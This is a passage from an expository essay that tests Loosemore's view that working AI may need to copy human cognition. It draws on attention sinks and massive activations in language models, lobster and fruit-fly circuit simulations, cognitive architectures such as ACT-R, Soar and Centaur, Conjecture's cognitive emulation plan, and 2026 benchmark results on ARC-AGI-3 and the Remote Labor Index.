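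Models differ in how much they depend on one part, though. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Removing the most active position in the list of activations makes LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt, while the same change lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly. Models can also depend on larger parts. Some consist of many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a small set of experts does serious damage, especially to mathematical reasoning.

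### Why a model needs somewhere to look

When researchers discovered these parts, nobody could say what they contributed to predicting words. The explanation involves attention, the process by which a model uses other tokens in the text when it updates the current one. Each layer has several attention heads. A head scores the current token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. One head might find the name that a pronoun refers to. If the current token isn't a pronoun, this head has no useful information to add, but its shares still have to add up to 100%.

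Trained models get around this with an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. If a head attends to four tokens with equal scores, each gets 25%, and the head adds an even mixture of irrelevant information. The shares are proportional to e raised to the power of the score, so if the first token scores 5 points more than the others, it gets 98% and the others get less than 1% each. If the first token also has almost nothing to pass on, the head adds almost nothing.

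Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the very tokens that have massive activations. Two years later, a group at New York University worked out most of the steps in between. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the first layers change it in the same fixed way in every text. This pushes almost any token in first place toward one particular pattern of activations.
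2. An early layer strongly amplifies that pattern, which produces the massive activations.
3. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's list to a standard size. The huge numbers swamp the rest, and all tokens that have them become nearly identical.
4. Heads learn to give this constant pattern a high score whenever they have nothing better to attend to.
5. One of the last layers adds equal and opposite numbers, which cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

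The third step is easy to check with two short lists, (2000, 1, 3) and (2000, 5, −2), that stand for different tokens. Dividing each list by its length as a vector gives about (1, 0.0005, 0.0015) and (1, 0.0025, −0.001), which are almost identical. The first step is also very reliable. In the seven models the group tested, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive activations when they came first.

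Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activations in each model they studied to a single layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one number in the input to such a layer controls whether massive activations appear. When this number rises above a threshold in some models, or falls below one in others, a few columns of the layer's weights dominate its output, and those columns already have the shape of the massive activations.

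### Designing the sinks out

If sinks exist to let a head do nothing, a model that has a simpler way to do nothing should not develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model, by giving each head an extra, learnable item to attend to that is always available and isn't part of the text. The model performed as well as the ordinary version and had no massive activations.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested a different remedy on much larger models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiplied the output of each head by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token. A gate near 0 directly suppresses the head's output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, the largest activations shrank from about 1,053 to 94, and perplexity improved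 from 6.03 to 5.76.

The extra parameters do not account for this improvement. A simpler version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.79, whereas a model with 400 million parameters added as extra experts reached only 5.96. The gated models also did better when the researchers extended them to texts much longer than those they had trained on, scoring 58.8 on a long-text test at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 without gates. Removing the sinks may not explain all these gains, because Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to gates letting a head compute a wider range of functions.

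Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated the possible causes by training many versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The "sink ratio" in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling inside each layer | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
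| One gate per head, set by the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per head, the same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Practice only at predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Perplexity hardly changes between rows. The second row shows that a model can have sinks without massive activations, and the last row shows that it can have massive activations with few sinks. The third and fourth rows support the idea that sinks let heads switch off, because a gate replaces the sinks only if it can respond to the current token. The last row suggests when this is useful. Many sink heads process nearby words, and attending to the first token keeps distant words from interfering. A model trained without short texts needs this less.

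Removing the sinks from a model that is already trained is much riskier. Shi and colleagues found that weakening the sinks a little improved scores slightly, but they advise against removing them entirely because the rest of the model has adapted to them.

### Whether this fits Loosemore's prediction

Loosemore would have expected much of this. Nobody planned the massive activations, and an engineer working from the task of predicting words would never have thought to put a number 10,000 times the usual size on the first token. An engineer who found these numbers and deleted them as errors would have destroyed the model.

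The critical weights are also hard to adjust on their own. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, which they treat as its super weights. Accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64%. Evidently, a weight can be essential because of how it works with the others, and changing it alone disrupts how they work together.

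Later results count against Loosemore's view. The tidy mind in the concept-builder story fails, but the tidy model here, which has a gate with an obvious purpose, works at least as well as the original. Researchers built a large model without massive activations little more than a year after the first thorough description of them. Restoring a missing part can also be easy. According to *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), fine-tuning brought the super weight of LLaMA 2 7B back to within 0.0001 of its original value, and fine-tuning a layer that has no super weight worked about as well.

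The reason sinks exist also counts against copying human cognition. The model's designers require the shares to add up to 100%, and sinks are a workaround for that constraint. They have no purpose once the designers relax it. Human thinking probably contains workarounds too, for neurons that are slow, noisy and short of energy. A close copy would include them, although a computer does not have the problems they solve.

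But attention sinks may have been an easy case. Researchers could hardly miss an activation 10,000 times larger than normal, but they would have no such clue to a mechanism spread over millions of ordinary weights. Qiu and colleagues also added their gates before training, so the rest of the model could develop around them. They found the best design by comparing more than 30 variants, not by deducing it from principles. Loosemore recommended this experimental style of work, though he wanted the experiments to start from human cognition.

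### Twenty million lobster circuits

Brains provide another test of how exact the hidden balance has to be. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons drives the muscles of the pylorus, the part of the stomach that filters food. Three types of neuron in the group fire in a repeating sequence, which biologists have studied for decades. If such a circuit worked only at one precise setting of its parts, an engineer would have almost no chance of finding that setting without measuring the animal.

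Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They took several versions of each type of neuron and several strengths for each connection, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. About 450,000, or one in 45, also matched the timing that the researchers had measured in living lobsters. These successful circuits differed widely. Two could produce almost the same rhythm even though a connection that was strong in one was weak in the other.

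About one in 45 of these 20 million circuits works, which counts against the idea that a nervous system works only if its parts are in one exact balance. The result also agrees with what Wolfram found in his trained arrays.

Loosemore could reply that all the circuits had the right ingredients. Prinz, Bucher and Marder varied the strengths of known connections between realistic neurons, and did not ask what would happen if a builder didn't know about one of the connections. The study therefore shows that a builder who knows all the parts has a lot of freedom in setting them, but not that the builder could leave out the opaque mechanism. It also covers only a stomach rhythm, and nobody knows whether thinking would work across as wide a range of settings.

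A model fitted to averaged data can fail even when every system in the average works. Suppose a circuit works whenever the product of two strengths is 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the averaged circuit would not work. In 2002, Marder, Jorge Golowasch and others showed that averaging the settings of many successful versions of a model neuron can produce one that behaves differently from all of them. Psychologists usually average their results over many people, so an AI that copies human cognition from those averages could end up with a mind that no person has.

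### Explaining a whole network

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that it is a mistake to try to explain a whole network by explaining its parts. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and do not expect anyone to reduce a network with hundreds of billions of parameters to mechanisms a person can understand. They point out that years of effort have produced little of practical use, and they would rather study patterns across the whole network, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules.

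Schoeman (2024) defends a similar view in *Epistemic Opacity*, a master's thesis in philosophy. Schoeman argues that neural networks are hard to understand for the same reason brains are, and that this difficulty is unsurprising because it is an emergent feature of a complex system. The argument is partly circular. One of the thesis's two criteria for emergence is that scientists have trouble giving a satisfying explanation, so calling a network's opacity emergent partly repeats that it is hard to explain. The other criterion, that the behaviour of the whole is not just the sum of what the parts do, is more informative. The super weights meet it, since removing one does far more harm than removing 7,000 other weights.

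The best evidence on the other side comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute made of units that respond to recognisable things. They then traced how those units affected one another on particular prompts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". To check this, the researchers swapped the Texas units for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

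They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the answer is in the nineties, another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95. Few engineers would design an adding machine this way, so someone trying to infer the mechanism from its purpose would miss it, though it is easy to understand once pointed out.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in model also computes some things differently from the original model, and it does not explain what determines where attention heads attend. Hendrycks and Hiscott can fairly say that explaining a handful of short prompts falls far short of explaining a whole model.

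Later research on sinks supports both sides. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sinks in that model. But each component is missing from some other model that still has sinks, so the explanation does not apply to every model, and a remedy designed for one may not work on another. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that sinks that look the same can have different functions. Some let a head do nothing, as in the example with four tokens, while others send the same information to many tokens. Researchers who see a familiar pattern in a new model therefore cannot assume they know what it does.

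These results make a complete explanation of any large model look unlikely, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Loosemore's advice needs the stronger premise that some individual parts can't be explained, because a system can be too big to explain in full even if each of its parts can be explained. Attention sinks and the unconnected cells in the evolved circuit both looked inexplicable at first, but researchers found a function for each. They have not yet explained the circuit's timekeeper, or what else a super weight does besides creating its massive activation. The circuit and the model containing the super weight each came from a search that could find the part without an explanation of it.

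## How far human cognition has been copied above the level of neurons

A copy of human thinking can match its behaviour, its process or its mechanism. A child might work out 4 + 3 by counting "5, 6, 7". A pocket calculator matches the behaviour by also giving 7. A program that counts up one number at a time matches the process too and, like the child, takes longer on 4 + 6. To match the mechanism, a copy needs parts that work like the child's memory and attention, so that it loses its place when the child would. Loosemore advises copying the mechanism at the level of concept-like units, which can succeed only if that level works properly without simulating the neurons beneath it.

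### The ladder of levels

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) depends on several assumptions, one of which is scale separation. Their example is a laser, which contains a vast number of atoms interacting with light. Physicists can accurately simulate how the beam grows and fades without following the atoms. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so predicting its large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow as well.

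Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles more. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed, which is a reason for caution. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore set out an ordered series of possible models, adapted from one that John Fiala proposed at their 2007 workshop.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
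| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when each one fires |
| 5 | Voltages, ion channels and currents within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and where they are in the cell |
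| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Cognitive-level emulation is near the top, at level 1, while Smolensky's networks are closer to level 3. Level 1 takes the least computing power but the most understanding, because the builder has to know what each part of the mind does. Further down, the builder can know less about thinking but needs far more data and computing power.

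A model at any level leaves out the details below that level. If one of those details affects what the person thinks next, the builder has to model a lower level. If every level depends on details below it, the builder has to keep going down until the computation or the scanning becomes impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would then be infeasible.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two thought it might also need some elements from levels 8 and 9, at least at first. Early copies may have to be more detailed than later ones because their builders will not yet know what they can omit.

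The poll concerned copies of particular brains. For general intelligence alone, it would be enough to build what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning but is not a copy of anyone. That may require less detail, though the poll provides no estimate of how much less.

### A fly's brain from its wiring

The best evidence about level 4 comes from the fruit fly, because biologists have mapped its brain down to individual synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons built from such a map, called a connectome. In the simulation, signals from other neurons push each neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Otherwise, the voltage drifts back to its resting value.

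Every neuron in the model has the same settings, although real neurons differ in shape and chemistry. The number of synapses between each pair of neurons comes from the map, and whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets comes from a prediction of which neurotransmitter it releases. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. At the value they chose, the model's equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

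Switching on the simulated neurons that taste sugar activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, in every run. When the connection strengths were shuffled, this happened in only one run out of 100.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, both in the model and in living flies they had engineered to respond to light. The model predicted that 11 types would move the mouthparts, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four caused movement. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no movement" would have been right about 92. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, with one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test in total, 91% were right, or 84% without this experiment.

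Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from biological details it leaves out. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its mouthparts, but it has no effect in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits others, which allows those others to fire. Simulated neurons never fire without input, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. This part of the circuit probably depends on background firing, which an engineer might well have dismissed as noise. The model also gets a neuron called Usnea wrong, perhaps because Usnea works through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. The model also omits electrical connections between neurons and internal states such as hunger.

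### Putting the copy in a body

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept the same neuron settings but used a map that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They ran the 172,433 neurons inside a simulated fly body, in arenas with walls and 32 odour sources. The fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached 18% when they rewired the network at random while preserving how many connections of each kind every neuron had, and 2% when they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off.

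This is strong evidence that the wiring matters, and that a very simple model of a neuron can be enough for some behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the simulated fly finds food the way a real one does, because the researchers wrote the rules that connect the network to the senses and legs. Stimulating a particular steering neuron turns a real fly towards the neuron's side, but under these rules it sends extra signal to the legs on that side, which turns the simulated fly the other way.

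The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven passed outright. In a real fly, one large neuron triggers an escape jump partly through electrical connections, which the map does not record. The simulated pathway failed until the researchers added those connections by hand. An odour also activated 68% of the simulated cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. The simulated fly could learn to avoid one particular smell only after the researchers brought this figure into a realistic range by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. So the level 4 copy reproduced the basic behaviour without tuning, but learning required a correction that the wiring does not supply.

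A simulated body can also move realistically when it is controlled by the wrong brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They trained a separate neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network could supply whatever the worm's neurons lacked. The same training might have made a randomly connected brain walk, so realistic walking is not evidence that a brain model is correct.

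They rushed the work out in response to Eon Systems, a company that announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a virtual fly following taste cues, cleaning itself and eating. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a few neurons in Shiu's brain model steer the body, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 research and now works for Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

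Later that year, enthusiasts released videos of fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) checked the ones whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly in the title had learned one piece of music and could not play any others.

An engineer can still benefit from a brain's wiring without copying it faithfully. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's connectome as the architecture of a neural network, then trained the network to control a simulated body. The wiring served as an inductive bias, and the network learned from fewer examples than the networks it was compared with.

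A map also does not show which parts a builder could leave out. *ApproxBrain* (2026) makes this point about connectomes and cites a simulation that Pugliese and colleagues reduced to a small circuit that could still produce walking. Such reductions show which neurons are enough within a model, but a living fly may need the others for something the model does not do.

### From flies to people

No one is close to repeating this work with a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

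Recording the neurons' activity is even harder. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess many of the settings that determine how a neuron responds.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that runs on a supercomputer at the scale of the human brain, which has 100 trillion synapses. But no one has the data needed to connect those synapses as they are connected in a human brain. The Allen Institute, which helped produce the 2025 report, expects emulation of a human brain to take a few more decades.

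Models of the whole human brain exist at levels 2 and 3, where they track regions or large groups of neurons. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) reports that most of them reproduce patterns of brain activity without performing any mental task. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a simplified model must be checked against both the detailed simulation it came from and signals from real brains, because it may agree with the simulation and still fail to match real brains if the simulation was wrong. So none of this work has yet identified a level above the neurons at which a working copy of human thinking could run.

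### Cognitive architectures

Psychologists have tried to reach such a level by working down from what people do. In 1973 Allen Newell complained that his colleagues were explaining one laboratory effect after another without moving towards a theory of the whole mind, and Loosemore made a similar complaint forty years later. Newell wanted a single set of mechanisms that could perform every task. Researchers have built cognitive architectures with this aim, and a survey by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos covered 84 of them.

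John Anderson's ACT-R is the best-known cognitive architecture meant to match human data. It has separate modules for vision, memory, goals and hand movements. The rest of the system can access only one item at a time from each module. ACT-R checks these items against a set of if-then rules and applies one rule roughly every 50 milliseconds.

One of Anderson's own experiments shows how a model runs. People memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared in between one and three sentences. They then had to say, as fast as possible, whether a sentence on a screen was one they had learned. In outline, an ACT-R model does this as follows:

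1. A rule directs attention to the first noun, and the vision module reads "hippie".
2. Another rule does the same for "park".
3. A third rule asks memory for a sentence that contains both words.
4. Each word passes activation to every stored sentence in which it occurs. The more sentences there are, the less each one gets.
5. The most active sentence comes to mind, and it arrives sooner if its activation is higher.
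6. If it matches the words on the screen, a rule presses the "yes" key.

In a simple version of the theory, the time to retrieve a memory is proportional to √(mn), where m is the number of sentences about the person and n is the number about the place. People took 1.11 seconds when m and n were both one, and 1.36 seconds when both were three. Fitting the theory to these two results gives a total time of 0.985 + 0.125√(mn) seconds. This formula predicts about 1.24 seconds when m and n are both two, and people took 1.20.

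This model matches the human process more closely than a program that only gives the right answers, because it also predicts how response time grows with the number of facts learned about something. The slowdown looks like a defect. A database does not slow down when it holds more facts about hippies, and an engineer would see no point in making it do so. Anderson's explanation is that a word connected with many facts is a poor clue to which of them a person needs now.

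Forgetting has a similar explanation. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the longer a word had been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that this decline followed much the same curve as human memory. Memories therefore fade roughly in line with how likely people are to need them. An engineer might omit these mechanisms as flaws, but the researchers who copied them worked out what they are for.

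Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom designed Soar more for solving problems. Suppose it must measure out one litre using a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap. Its rules propose filling either jug, but none ranks one option above the other. Soar treats this deadlock as a new problem. It simulates each option and finds that filling the small jug works. It can then pour that water into the large jug, refill the small one and use it to top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug. Soar then stores a new rule that ranks filling the small jug higher in that situation, so it does not get stuck there again. Soar therefore gets faster with practice, as people do.

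Neither architecture became generally capable. In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise, but they relied on more than 5,000 rules specific to that job. ACT-R models have matched people's speed, errors and learning in many experiments, but researchers usually had to write a new set of rules for each. Most of the intelligence lies in those rules, and ACT-R provides no way to acquire the millions of pieces of knowledge that an adult has. It also usually receives its perceptions ready-made, such as the word "hippie" instead of a pattern of light.

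Loosemore might say that the builders mollycoddled these systems too, because he wanted concepts to form through experience and these systems mostly start with concepts that people have written. Their record is therefore poor evidence about the mechanisms he had in mind. But it shows that a system can reproduce human thinking in hundreds of small tasks and still lack whatever lets people move on to the next task unaided.

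### Centaur

In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a single model meant to predict human choices across many tasks, in *Nature*. They wrote out the transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including what each participant saw and chose. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained the added parameters to predict the choices.

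Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than the original language model did, and better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for nearly all of the experiments. On average it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, while the language model gave it 56% and the specialised models 57%. (These are geometric averages, which penalise a confident wrong prediction heavily.)

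Centaur also predicted people's answers better than the original language model on tasks that differed from its training. The researchers replaced the spaceships in one game with magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and asked logical reasoning questions, which the training data did not include. A model that had only memorised the 160 experiments should have failed these tests.

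Many processes can lead to the same choice, so a model can predict people's choices without copying how they make them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. It could also output reaction times of one millisecond, far too short for a nerve signal to travel from a person's eye to the hand. ACT-R copies human limits like these much better, although it predicts far fewer kinds of choice.

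Later experiments suggest how a model could predict human choices so well without sharing the process behind them. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, even if it has no information about the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued that Centaur may use a shortcut of this kind, because a model trained in a similar way could predict choices without a description of the task. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to tell Centaur always to give the same answer, it often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. But it did best with the correct instructions, so the instructions do affect its predictions.

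Another test is to let the model take part in an experiment itself, since a copy of the human process should be able to run on its own. In the main evaluation, Centaur sees a real person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, which keeps its predictions from drifting away from human behaviour. In August 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur continued from its own choices instead, its behaviour differed systematically from that of people. Binz and colleagues had reported some successes with this kind of test, so the result probably depends on the task.

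Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur's internal activations predict brain scans better than those of the original language model. This is some evidence that Centaur processes information as people do, but activity in two systems can still correlate when they represent the same information and use it differently. Centaur thus resembles the diary-trained language model of Zanichelli and colleagues, but with records from 60,000 people instead of one person's diary.

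Centaur may still help researchers find the process behind people's choices. Binz's team used another language model to suggest a simple strategy that people might follow when choosing between products. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the strategy did not, and used these to improve the strategy until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This is close to the search that Loosemore proposed, although here the result was a short rule that a person can fully understand.

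### Emulating thought for the sake of safety

Conjecture, a company in London, wanted to copy human thinking for a different reason. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company expected other routes to AGI to succeed but considered the resulting systems dangerous, because no one understands how they work or can predict what they will be able to do. It wanted its own machines to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

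Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step, as long as no unaccounted-for computation happened in the background. In the terms used here, Conjecture wanted to copy the process without the mechanism. It called any computation that nobody understands "Magic", and planned to use as little of it as possible and to keep track of where it was. People could then keep a system's abilities within the human range, where laws and institutions already work fairly well. Conjecture admitted that this would be a slower path to AGI.

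Conjecture withheld the technical details of *Cognitive Emulation* to avoid helping its competitors, so there was little for anyone to check. Readers who commented complained that it described a wish and gave no method. Several doubted that such a system could compete with deep learning, and one said it sounded like earlier attempts at AI, which had worked much less well. Others pointed out that people are not especially safe. A human-like system that runs much faster than a person, or in thousands of copies, might not stay within human limits for long.

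A chess player raised a more basic difficulty when he said he could explain how he worked through possible moves, but not how he sensed which moves looked good. Most of his ability came from that intuition. Conjecture itself counted much of human intuition as Magic. A system that plays chess for human reasons will therefore contain a large part that nobody can inspect. A system can reason as people do and be fully open to inspection only in the kinds of thinking that people can spell out, such as following a procedure or checking an argument.

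The conflict is worse if Loosemore is right that a faithful copy would work because of mechanisms no one can explain. In that case, removing the Magic will also remove some of the intelligence.

In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. In this version, people write the structure of a piece of reasoning as a program, and language models carry out the steps. That makes the overall process easier to inspect, but each step still depends on the kind of trained network Conjecture had hoped to use as little as possible. The company has not publicly shown a system that reasons in human-like steps across the range of work an educated adult can do.

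## What AI systems built without copying cognition have shown

In 2008 Loosemore forecast that AI research would keep producing partial successes that never combined. The neural networks that developers have since trained without a model of how people think are the best available test of that forecast.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of small computer games with no stated rules or goal. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so having read widely helps little.

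A model's score for a level is (h/a)^2, where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the model took. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes scores at least about 4%. In March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they can't have finished many levels beyond the first in each game.

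Scores then rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78% as the best verified score in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November. In another post that month, he quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

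| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard setup, a model takes only the notes it chooses to keep from one turn to the next. The last column comes from a setup where the model's hidden reasoning also carries over and the software condenses long histories. (The 100% figure is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.) OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but Sol finished all six levels with those settings.

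Much of what the models lacked in these games was therefore a memory of their own reasoning. An engineer who started from what the system needs to do would immediately think to include such a memory, so it is a transparent mechanism.

The test leaves out much, including language, other people, physical skill and time pressure. It counts a model's actions but not its thinking. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of 55 games, most of which people can solve in a few minutes. The foundation accepted a game if at least two out of ten people solved it completely, so the human score of 100% doesn't describe an average person.

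Developers can also train a model on many similar games. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of ARC-AGI, the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, which its instructions had not mentioned. The foundation now keeps most of its games private and makes them unlike the public ones. This makes memorising answers useless but does not rule out training on similar games.

### Paid work and an open conjecture

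*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, architectural drawings and data visualisations. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

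Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra, which plays the puzzle games efficiently, scored about 21%. Mowshowitz thinks the gain on this index alone shows that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI could not do before.

This test is closer to ordinary work than a puzzle game is, but it leaves out projects that need a conversation with the client, teamwork or physical labour. It also evaluates each project separately, so it does not measure whether an agent would improve over a year, as a new employee would. The best model still fails on most of the projects.

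By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs (points joined by lines). The conjecture is that if a graph has no "bridge" (a line whose removal would cut one part off from another), one can always choose a collection of loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because every edge borders two faces.

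Few people could find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for about fifty years. But mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, and anyone who thinks they have a proof can check it step by step. In most work, the problem isn't stated precisely and the answer can't be checked step by step. Finding a proof is also no evidence that a system can choose worthwhile problems for itself.

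### Uneven ability

The model that proved the conjecture scored 7.78% on the puzzle games in the same month. It is hard to imagine a person with that combination of abilities. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on such puzzles, reports more generally that the tasks that are difficult for people are not the ones that are difficult for AI systems. If the systems worked as people do, we would expect the same tasks to be difficult for both.

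ARC-AGI-3's designers argued in March that a model can reason well only in areas it knows a lot about and where its answers can be checked exactly during training, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. GPT-6 Astra's later success on unfamiliar games suggests that this limit is less firm, though games with a definite winning condition are still easier to check than most work.

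*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how AI abilities remain uneven in practice. Mollick defines AGI as performing as well as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He asked it to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. No instructions seemed to exist, so the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that ran the first time.

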